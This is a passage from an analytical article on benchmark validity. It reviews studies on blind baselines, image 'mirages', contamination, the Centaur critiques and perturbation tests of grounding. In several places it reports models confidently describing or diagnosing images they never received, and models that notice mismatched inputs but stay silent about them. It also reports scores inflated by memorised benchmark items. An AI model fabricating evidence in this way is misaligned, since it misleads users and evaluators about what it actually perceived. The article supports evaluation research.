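On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the volunteers on any of the five points. On the new scenarios, three models did worse at identifying what mattered, although none did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning because the scenarios already point out what matters, which is the hardest part to work out.

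The experiments support that conclusion only in part. The new scenarios contained more irrelevant details and were less familiar than the published ones, which the models may have seen in training. Either difference, or both, may explain why the models lost their advantage. The researchers also compared the best human response to each scenario with each model's first response. This makes the human standard harder to beat, but it can't easily explain the reversal, because they did the same in both experiments.

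The assessors' judgements are another weak point. In the second experiment, assessors rated responses written by professional philosophers no higher than those written by the general public. Either philosophers are no better at this task or the assessors couldn't recognise the better responses. On average, 73% of assessors agreed on the winner of each comparison, but eight or nine people choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%. Kilov and colleagues also accept that differences in writing style may have influenced the choices. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about current ones.

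Even a cleaner version of the experiment would not show what the model based its verdict on. A model has to notice the thin children before they can affect its advice to Ethan, but it might list them as important and still arrive at its advice in some other way.

Low scores can mislead as well as high ones, because a model may fail a content-only test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) describes a small benchmark on which twelve leading models had to apply a moral principle step by step. Follow-up experiments suggested that much of their poor performance came from the required output format and the framing of the task. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) also dispute the broadly pessimistic conclusions of recent work, including the rubric-based results from MoReBench.

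### Whether people would pass

People also get credit for moral competence largely because of their verdicts, and they often misstate their reasons. A juror who convicts out of prejudice may sincerely believe that the evidence persuaded her. In a Stanford class on the *Nature* paper (slides titled *Moral evaluations*), a student asked whether anyone could prove that humans are morally competent by the paper's standard for models.

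One reply is that people share a background that makes the inference reasonable. Konigsberg's point about pain also applies here. Someone who says it is wrong to break a promise has probably made promises, kept some, and been let down by others. She and her listeners learned the word "wrong" in situations like those, so they have good reason to think her verdict responds to the same features of the case that theirs would.

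The tests also suit people better than models. May notes that psychologists designed existing moral tests to reveal human biases and errors. A good score therefore rules out some mistakes that people tend to make, but models can go wrong in other ways. A model may also have read the published answers to every dilemma, which few people have done. A right answer is therefore stronger evidence of grounding when it comes from a person, who is much less likely to be recalling it.

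This reply justifies some trust in people's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the reasons they give are the real ones. It also doesn't mean a model must explain itself perfectly to count as competent. If a model's verdicts changed when the relevant facts did, and only then, across a wide range of new cases, that would be better evidence of competence than most people ever have to provide.

### Adding a check against sources

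Benchmark designers can go beyond an answer key by checking a model's factual claims against the sources it found. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark from the company Mercor, does this for some of its 400 private tasks, which cover shopping, food, gaming and home improvement. In one practice task, a man in Halifax, Canada, wants to buy his brother a laptop that runs a particular game and costs no more than 800 Canadian dollars.

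The grading has three steps. An AI judge first decides whether the response meets a criterion, such as recommending laptops within the budget. If it doesn't, it scores 0 on that criterion. If it does, the second step is to look up whether the criterion depends on information from the web, as 74% of shopping criteria and 42% of gaming criteria do. For those criteria, the third step is to compare the claim with the web source. The response gains a point if the source supports the claim and loses one if it doesn't.

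In November 2025, Mercor tested ten models with web search turned on. GPT 5.1 did best on the source checks, passing 70.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro did worst, passing 38.0%. The judge applied these checks only to claims that had already met the criterion. Marking on content alone would therefore have given all of these claims full credit, including the 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims that failed the source checks.

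An overall score can hide this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.7% across the benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 38.3%. But Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate on the criteria that needed a source check was 27.6 percentage points below its pass rate on all criteria, while Opus 4.5's was 12.0 points above its own. The food and home-improvement tasks had no source checks, so unsupported claims did not lower a model's score on them.

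The index calls a claim "grounded" if the web source backs it, even if the model didn't get the claim from that source. Like the recalled "Berlin", a laptop price remembered from training would earn the point if the linked shop charged the same amount. A failed check is more informative, because if the price isn't on the page, the model probably didn't get it there. Even then, the shop may have changed the price since, or the judge may have made a mistake.

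## Scores of models denied the evidence

A tester can measure how much a benchmark depends on its images by removing them and asking the same questions again, with the wording, answer options and instructions unchanged. The new score is the blind baseline. The method works equally well for a passage of text. If the score barely falls, a system could have earned most of the original score without the evidence.

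Sattigeri (2026) notes in *GroundBench* that question-only baselines in visual question answering led to datasets such as VQA v2, which pairs similar images that have different answers to the same question. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). A 2018 classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 35 percentage points higher than always choosing the most common label, according to Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

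### Describing images that aren't there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) applied the method to leading models that take both images and text. It first tested what the models do when an image is missing. Its question set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions across 20 categories and no images. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a *mirage*, a confident description of something the model never received.

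On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate for most models to between 90% and 100%. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. The model named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. The companies' chat apps noticed missing images more often than the same models did through their programming interfaces, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment. The rates therefore depend heavily on what the prompt implies, although nothing in the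 prompt gave the model a reason to diagnose melanoma.

### How much of a score survives

A mirage can still lead to the right answer, and a benchmark will give it full credit. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage score*:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them, so its mirage score was 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63%. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, and its designers had already tried to filter out questions that text-only models could solve.

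GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when tested without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

These figures overstate how much the questions give away their answers, because the formula does not correct for lucky guesses. Random guessing would get 25% of four-option questions right. Subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's scores leaves 22.9 and 51.0 points, which lowers the ratio from 63% to 45%. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, which make up the researchers' version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

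Asadi and colleagues also say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. Their own counts don't support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images correctly without seeing them, or 32.1%, and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than its accuracy without them. Unless those counts come from a separate run, the claim is too strong.

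### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then trained a model to exploit the wording of questions. They trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions without their images from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

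The comparison is weak evidence about medical skill, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. It does show that a high ReXVQA score can't establish that a system used the X-ray. It also shows that a measured blind baseline is only a minimum for what a blind system could score, because a better guesser might score higher. For some tests, however, designers can calculate the highest score a blind system could reach.

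How testers ask the questions also affects the baseline. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 in two ways. In one, they left out the image without saying so. In the other, they told the model the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On all three benchmarks they tried, the model was less accurate when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with the image silently left out in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

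They suggest that a model that assumes an image is present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. But the instruction to guess also asked for a reason, and knowing that the image was missing may have made the model more cautious. The researchers tested only one model this way and didn't examine its internal workings. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who screen questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that it can answer without the image.

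### Filtering out the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for comparing models on questions that none of them can answer without images. Testers first run every model without images. They then remove every question that any model got right, and score all the models on the rest with images. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and remove the questions it answers correctly.

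The researchers tried B-Clean with three models and skipped the optional step. B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions in each benchmark, leaving 428 in MMMU-Pro, 514 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 240 in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA. The table shows accuracy with images before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
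| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout, but the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM.

The number of questions removed is a poor guide to how many were answerable from the text, because models can guess correctly. If three models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 58% of them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to five models and ten datasets. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, less than the 70% that random guessing would have flagged. It also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions that weren't yes-or-no, which is a better guide because models can rarely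 get those right by luck.

The scores after cleaning are more useful because each model had answered all the remaining questions wrongly without images. Every correct answer on the cleaned benchmark is therefore a changed answer, a point that Asadi and colleagues don't emphasise. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, so GPT-5.1's 67.1% on MMMU-Pro is strong evidence that the images affected its answers. Its 15.4% on MicroVQA is not strong evidence, because guessing again among five options would average 20%.

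### Later models and other benchmarks

In their October 2026 follow-up, Ahmed and colleagues also measured how much images helped newer models. They gave 4,751 questions, with and without images, to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the models' average accuracy on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% |
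| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 34% | 88% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 41% | 43% |

The models could rarely work out what a document said without seeing it. The 70% to 80% in *Mirage* therefore partly reflects its choice of benchmarks. The medical results here are less certain, because a limit on response length cut off long answers and may have lowered some scores. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so these averages include only 805 questions from it.

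Newer models still answer confidently when the image is useless. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models black images and pictures that didn't match the question. Claude Opus 4.8 responded without any sign of doubt to 76% of these inputs, Kimi K3 to 92% and GPT-5.4 to 97% (percentages converted from the paper's figures).

These rates aren't comparable with the 60% on Phantom-0, because two-thirds of the unsuitable inputs were real pictures. The judge saw only the response, so an accurate description of the wrong picture could count as a mirage. When Ahmed and colleagues checked a similar judge against human labels, people agreed with only 48% of the mirages it flagged, though the judge was much more reliable on black images.

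Miah and colleagues also told the models to classify the image as related or unrelated to the question before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 then accepted 15% of the unsuitable inputs, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. These models could often detect the mismatch, but they rarely reported it unless prompted to.

Training can make models more likely to point out a blank or wrong image. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten smaller models to decline in these cases, which cut their mirage rates from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The hardest cases were wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. To decline these, a model has to compare the image with the question, while declining a blank image shows only that it checks for a picture. In one model, the mirage rate after training was 0.4% for blank images but 24% for wrong images of the right kind. The training also made that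 model decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had the correct image, depending on the training run.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

Removing the image can also reveal that testers have put the answer in the text. Sattigeri's GroundBench, published in September 2026, shows a model an image of an object and asks which part a robot should act on, where that part is and what to do with it. The prompt has six versions. One has only the image, and another adds the type of object. Three more add the part's name and category, its location, or both. The fullest also describes how the part moves.

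Sattigeri tested three OpenAI models on 19 objects with moving parts. Always choosing the most common action would have been right for 10 of them. No model got more than 10 right when given only the image, or the image and the type of object. For prompts that gave more information than this, the table shows the number of correct actions, first with the image and then without it.

| Added to the type of object | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
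|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the part | 5 → 5 | 5 → 9 | 10 → 11 |
| Name and category of the part | 14 → 11 | 13 → 12 | 13 → 17 |
| Name, category and location | 16 → 9 | 13 → 12 | 17 → 17 |
| All of these and how the part moves | 13 → 11 | 10 → 10 | 15 → 17 |

Given only the part's location, the models copied the coordinates almost perfectly but did no better than the constant answer. Given the part's category, such as "hinge_door" or "slider_button", they did much better. In this set of objects, all parts in a category take the same action, so a model could get every action right from a five-line list of categories and their actions, without using the image. GPT-5 did at least as well without the image as with it in all four rows.

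GPT-4o mini's drop from 16 to 9 suggests that the image mattered to that model. But Sattigeri ran each prompt only once, and nearly all of the model's responses with images needed reformatting before scoring. With only 19 objects, a few changed answers also make a large difference to the score.

In another test, Sattigeri kept the image and asked about a different part of the same object. GPT-5 gave the right action for the new part in 86% of 74 cases. It may have used the image, but it could again have inferred the action from the part's category, and Sattigeri didn't repeat this test without images.

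### What a blind score leaves open

As with the Berlin document, a model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger tested an analogous possibility in language inference. A model trained only on hypotheses was right on 70% of examples in a standard dataset, compared with 91% for a model trained on both premises and hypotheses.

They took 300 of these examples that a simpler model had got right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox through a green field, and in the edited one, she is sitting on it in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label both times.

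The model trained on both sentences got about 73% of the edited examples right, so it often used the premise even when it could have answered without it. It did worst, at 42%, on examples where the edit turned an open hypothesis into a supported one. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high blind baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that they are. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and data.

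Ahmed and colleagues explain why training may leave a model free to ignore its images. Training lowers a *loss*, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answers. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains. The best possible model that ignores images then has a higher loss than the best possible model that uses them by exactly:

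H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes "yes" 95% likely and the image settles the answer, ignoring the image loses only 0.29 bits per question on average, compared with 1 bit if both answers were equally likely. When questions are this predictable, training rewards a model only slightly for learning to use the image. That makes it more plausible that a model ignores the image, but doesn't show that any particular model does.

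A low blind score is also inconclusive. Clever Hans needed his sight, but only to watch the questioner, and a model can likewise rely on the wrong thing in an X-ray. Suppose one hospital stamps a mark in the corner of its images and most of its patients are seriously ill. A model could do well by finding the mark and ignoring the lungs, but would still do badly without the images. Srikanth and Rudinger cite earlier work making the general point that a low blind baseline doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

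*Mirage Probes* (2026), which trains detectors on models' internal activations, labels its examples by comparing each model's responses with and without the image. That comparison wouldn't expose the hospital mark either, because removing the image removes both the mark and the lungs. A tester would have to change only one of them.

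## Tests that change the question or the input

A tester could find out whether a model relies on the lungs in an X-ray or on a hospital's stamp by erasing only the stamp, then copying the stamp onto a healthy patient's X-ray. If the model relies on the lungs, its diagnosis for each X-ray should stay the same after the edit. The same method works on written questions, where the most likely problem is that the model is relying on a remembered answer.

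### Cutting questions short

Benchmark questions often end up in training data with their answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*. A model that has memorised a question can complete it from the opening words, which it could not do through mathematical skill alone. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this to test Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

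One prompt contained only the start of a math question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it in the exact words of the original, with the condition that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then worked through the problem and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, generated a different question, about divisors, and answered that one.

The table shows what happened when the models saw only the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a newer set of problems.

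| Model and benchmark | Completed the question exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Two years of AIME, an American competition, show a similar contrast. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 but none of the 30 from 2025, which students took after the model's release.

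The comparison includes a second model because some endings are easy to guess. When the prompt contained 80% of each MATH-500 problem, even Llama completed 17.8% of them exactly. A model can also get the right answer by luck, as Llama once did when it reached the correct number for an incomplete AIME problem through faulty reasoning.

These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence about how it answers the complete questions. The maths version may be able to solve many of the problems it remembers, so memory and reasoning may each be enough to produce its answers to those. Failure to complete a question also doesn't prove that the question is new to the model, which could have learned from a translation or a reworded copy.

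After filling in the missing half of a question, Qwen2.5 often wrote a coherent solution, sometimes including unexecuted Python code. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data contained worked solutions as well as answers. Someone grading only the steps would have had no reason to suspect that the model was recalling them.

### New problems and random rewards

A tester can also keep the whole question but change a detail so that the right answer changes. Suppose the question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. These are the divisors of 24 other than 1, and 24 has eight divisors, so the answer is 7. If the exponent is changed to 36, which has nine divisors, the answer becomes 8. A model that works out the problem should then give 8, while one that recalls the original answer should still give 7.

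Wu and colleagues generated problems that no model could have seen. Their program built 1,000 arithmetic expressions of each length from 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. With the usual chat formatting, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell gradually as the number of steps increased, as we would expect of a system that carries out each step and sometimes makes a mistake.

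These problems were meant to explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its rewarded answers more likely. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on maths benchmarks even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. Llama improved little or not at all with the same training.

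Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the chat formatting, which had lowered its starting score. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to a limit built into the training method. If a word's probability rises or falls by more than 20%, the method pushes it back. When a model already gives a word an 85% chance, a 20% rise would take it past 100%, so the method can only ever push that word's probability up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever output was already very likely, which for a memorised problem is the right answer.

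On the generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards had small, unstable effects, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues say this rules out the rival explanation that Qwen2.5 benefits from random rewards because it is good at maths.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the generated problems differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, whereas they marked MATH-500 answers simply right or wrong. Altering the MATH-500 problems would have been a closer comparison. The completed questions remain the best evidence of contamination, since skill at arithmetic can't explain them.

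### Whether Centaur read its instructions

An ungrounded answer can be right because the model memorised it, or because a pattern in the input happens to predict it. Critics argued that a model called Centaur relied on such patterns.

In July 2025, Centaur's creators presented it in *Nature* as a model that could predict and simulate human behaviour in psychology experiments. They had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each record gives the instructions in text, then describes what the participant saw, chose and received on every trial. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

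The score measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choice each person made. This is content-only scoring, with human behaviour as the reference. A high score could mean that Centaur responds to the task as people do, or that it has learned people's habits, such as pressing the same key several times in a row.

According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, critics changed the instruction to "Please choose option A" and Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The critique itself, Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2026), describes a different experiment, in which they told the model always to output the letter J where each choice appears. They measured how well Centaur predicted what people had done, so there were no correct answers for it to keep choosing.

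They used the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best, and changed the input in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with the order to output J.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of choices.

Centaur still beat the specialised psychological models on all four tasks after either of the first two changes, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. But every change made its predictions significantly worse, so it had been using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

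Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand its instructions, but the experiment with the letter J is poor evidence for this. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the text after the false instruction still described a real participant who had never received it. Centaur could have understood the instruction to output J and still sensibly predicted that the participant, who had been pressing other keys, would continue to do so.

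They also expected a model that understands the tasks to perform at about chance when it sees only past choices. But people's choices are related to one another, so even an ideal predictor would beat chance using past choices alone. Someone may repeat a choice because it was rewarded last time, out of habit regardless of the reward, or for both reasons. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) addresses this by simulating participants whose decision rule is known. The researchers can then work out how removing part of the input should change the predictions, which is a fairer standard than chance.

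The result with choices alone is still a serious problem for Centaur's main claim. If a model can beat psychologists' theories on two tasks without knowing what the tasks are, beating those theories is weak evidence that it has captured how people think. An earlier critique, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reported the same weakness and found that Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some other tasks without the choice history.

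Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the charge more thoroughly on fourteen smaller models they trained on Centaur's data. They divided each prompt into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices. In one condition, they kept the sentence patterns but replaced the details with generic placeholders, so the prompt no longer showed which shape a participant saw or whether a response was right. This change would barely have affected a model that relied on past choices and the layout of the text.

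Across 27 experiments, replacing trial content with placeholders removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, by Oh and Gobet's measure, and left their predictions worse than chance. The models must have been using the content of the trials. However, missing information can't fully explain a score below chance, since a predictor that knew nothing could score at chance by giving every option equal probability. The models were making confident wrong predictions, perhaps because they had never seen such placeholders, so some of the 75.7% may reflect the unfamiliar prompt rather than the lost information.

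Shuffling the trials gave a clearer result. It made no difference in an experiment with independent trials, but it did in one where earlier responses determined what came next. Shuffling would affect people doing the task in the same way.

Another way to change the input is to remove the human choices that guide a model's predictions. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes everything that person has done so far. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) instead had it play through experiments using its own earlier choices. In one task, the option with the highest reward changed partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. In a card-sorting task outside its training, it stuck with outdated rules more than people do.

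Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science when it published its article. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told the outlet that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof. His assessment is fair to the critics, and Oh and Gobet's results partly meet that burden for models of this kind. Such models most likely use both the task and the choice history, in proportions that vary between experiments.

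### How many changes a test needs

Oh and Gobet had to vary several parts of the prompt separately to find out which ones mattered. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, calculate how many separate changes are necessary. In their example, a model watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports its speed:

speed = pixels moved per frame × millimetres per pixel × frames per second

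The model has to get the first quantity from the droplet's movement and the second from the ruler. The prompt can state the third. A tester can then make three changes and use the formula to work out how each should affect the answer.

Relabeling the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the length should double the reported speed. Doubling the size of the whole frame should not change the speed, because the droplet crosses twice as many pixels but each pixel represents half the distance. Doubling the stated frame rate should double the speed, because the same movement took half the time.

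The table shows how many times larger the reported speed becomes after each change. The rows for systems that use only part of the input follow from Khanbayov and colleagues' equation for these ratios.

| System | Ruler label doubled | Frame size doubled | Frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the movement | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
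| Uses only the frame rate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always gives the same number | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single column is enough to identify the grounded system. Changing the label doesn't distinguish it from a system that ignores the frame rate or one that ignores the movement, nor does it distinguish a system that ignores only the ruler from one that ignores everything. Changing the frame size is a worse test on its own, because a system that always says "one metre per second" gives exactly the right response. Changing the frame rate doesn't distinguish the grounded system from three others.

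Two columns are not enough either. On label and size, the grounded system ties with one that doesn't use the frame rate. On label and frame rate, it ties with one that doesn't use the movement, and on size and frame rate, it ties with one that uses only the frame rate. With all three columns, every row is different.

To show that this holds for more than the six systems in the table, suppose that a system's reported speed has the form

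κ × d^θ₁ × c^θ₂ × f^θ₃

where d is the movement in pixels, c the scale in millimetres per pixel, f the frame rate and κ a constant. Each exponent θ measures how strongly the report depends on one input. An exponent of 0 means that the system ignores that input, and a grounded system has 1 for all three. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the three ratios into three simple equations:

log₂(ratio for the label) = θ₂

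log₂(ratio for the size) = θ₁ − θ₂

log₂(ratio for the frame rate) = θ₃

The first equation gives θ₂, adding the first two gives θ₁, and the third gives θ₃. With only two of the equations, infinitely many combinations of exponents would fit the results.

Each change gives one equation, and the rank is the number of equations that aren't combinations of the others. In general, the results determine how much a system depends on each of its n inputs if and only if the rank is n (the *rank condition*), so at least n changes are needed. Multiplying the ruler's label by ten instead of two doesn't help, because it gives the first equation again with larger numbers.

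The paper's title is too sweeping for some purposes. A single change can show that a system uses one input, though never that it uses all of several inputs. Changing the label determines θ₂ without the other tests. That change is enough to test whether the ruler affects the answer, just as moving a stamp is enough to test whether the stamp affects a diagnosis. A tester needs the other changes when the answer stays the same and they want to know how much else the system ignores.

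The theorem also applies only to systems whose reports follow the formula with fixed exponents, which are exactly the systems that respond to a given change the same way for every video. It doesn't cover a model that reads the ruler on some clips and guesses on others, and that model's average ratio depends partly on which clips the tester chose.

### The highest score a blind system can reach

Khanbayov and colleagues also asked the models to state the ruler's scale. For this question, they could calculate the best possible blind score without running any model.

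The videos come in three versions in equal numbers, with the label halved, unchanged or doubled. An answer counts as right if it is within 10% of the labeled value. If the original scale is 1, the acceptable answers are 0.45 to 0.55 for the halved label, 0.9 to 1.1 for the unchanged one and 1.8 to 2.2 for the doubled one.

These ranges don't overlap, so any number a system gives can be right for only one of the three versions. A system that doesn't read the ruler can't match its number to the version, so it scores at most 1/3. Guessing at random can't raise the maximum, because it only averages scores that are each at most 1/3. A system that always gives the original scale scores exactly 1/3.

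The calculation requires that the ranges not overlap, because otherwise one number could be right for two versions and a blind system could score higher. It also requires that nothing else in the video, such as a different background, give away the version, because a system could use that instead of the ruler. In general, the ceiling equals the share of the most common version, so leaving out the unaltered videos would raise it to 1/2.

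A score is evidence that a model reads the ruler only if it is clearly above the ceiling. With 243 answers, a model would need a true success rate of about 41% to have an 80% chance of scoring that high. It would need about 47% to 51% if answers about the same clip tend to be right or wrong together.

### Three models and a falling droplet

Khanbayov and colleagues ran the tests on 27 high-speed clips of droplets, with three wordings of each prompt. None of the three models came near the ceiling. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B never stated the scale correctly in 243 attempts each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated it correctly once in 240.

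A score of zero is worse than the best blind strategy, but it doesn't show that these models used the image. They gave nearly constant answers that happened to be wrong. The marks on the ruler were a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) apart. Qwen3-VL always answered 1 millimetre, Gemini nearly always did, and Qwen2.5-VL usually answered 0.5. None of those numbers is within 10% of any of the three labels.

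When the researchers told the models to ignore the video and always report the ruler's true scale, all three complied and scored exactly 1/3, which was higher than their scores when they tried to read the ruler.

The researchers had made the same mistake at first, taking the ruler for a millimetre ruler. They noticed the error because their measured speeds differed by an average of 40% from what the laws of free fall predict. With the right spacing, the difference was 6.7%. If the ruler had been a millimetre ruler, the constant answer of 1 would have put Gemini and Qwen3-VL at or close to 1/3, even though they would have produced that answer in the same way.

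The next table shows how the reported speeds responded to each change, as average ratios.

| Change | Grounded | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler label halved | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Ruler label doubled | 2 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Frame size halved | 1 | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
| Frame size doubled | 1 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Frame rate halved | 0.5 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
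| Frame rate doubled | 2 | 4.57 | not tested | not tested |

Halving the label should have halved Gemini's reported speed, but it raised the speed by almost as much as doubling the label did. Testing only the doublings might have suggested that Gemini was reading the ruler, because its results for the doubled label and doubled frame, 1.65 and 1.02, look fairly close to the grounded values of 2 and 1.

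Only Qwen2.5-VL went through all three changes, so the full theorem could apply only to it, but it falls outside the family that the theorem covers. Halving the label gives θ₂ = 0.33 and doubling it gives θ₂ = −0.31, so no single exponent fits both. The model reported 1.5 metres per second on most items, but 3.5 on 24 of the 81 with unaltered clips. It almost never gave the higher figure once the label had changed, which would explain why both changes lowered its average.

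In principle, testing the same change at a second size adds nothing to the rank, but doing so revealed that the theorem didn't apply. A tester who has only a few runs left should probably use some of them to repeat a change in the opposite direction.

Changing the frame rate had the largest effect, but the effect was erratic. When the frame rate was doubled, the average ratio was 4.57 but the median was only 1.25, so a few large jumps account for most of the average. Unlike the other tests, this one gave both the frame rate and the ruler's scale as text.

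In a further test, the researchers stated the scale in words, but still none of the models responded to the changes in label and frame size as a grounded model would. Difficulty reading the ruler therefore doesn't fully explain these failures. The models may have been unable to convert pixels into distances, or the unfamiliar mix of text and video may have interfered. The experiment used 27 clips from one recording session, so it provides little evidence of how models handle other videos. It is more useful for showing how a flat response can be misread.

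Ordinary accuracy scores would have been misleading here too. Qwen2.5-VL's speed estimates were within 30% of the truth on only 7% of the unaltered items, but within 40% on 53% of them. The share rose so much because the answer it gave most often, 1.5 metres per second, fell within the wider margin for many of the faster droplets.

### When the altered version is harder or less believable

Altering a question can make it harder, so a model that fails the new version may still have reasoned its way through the old one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured how large this effect can be. The study used 60 unpublished graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words.

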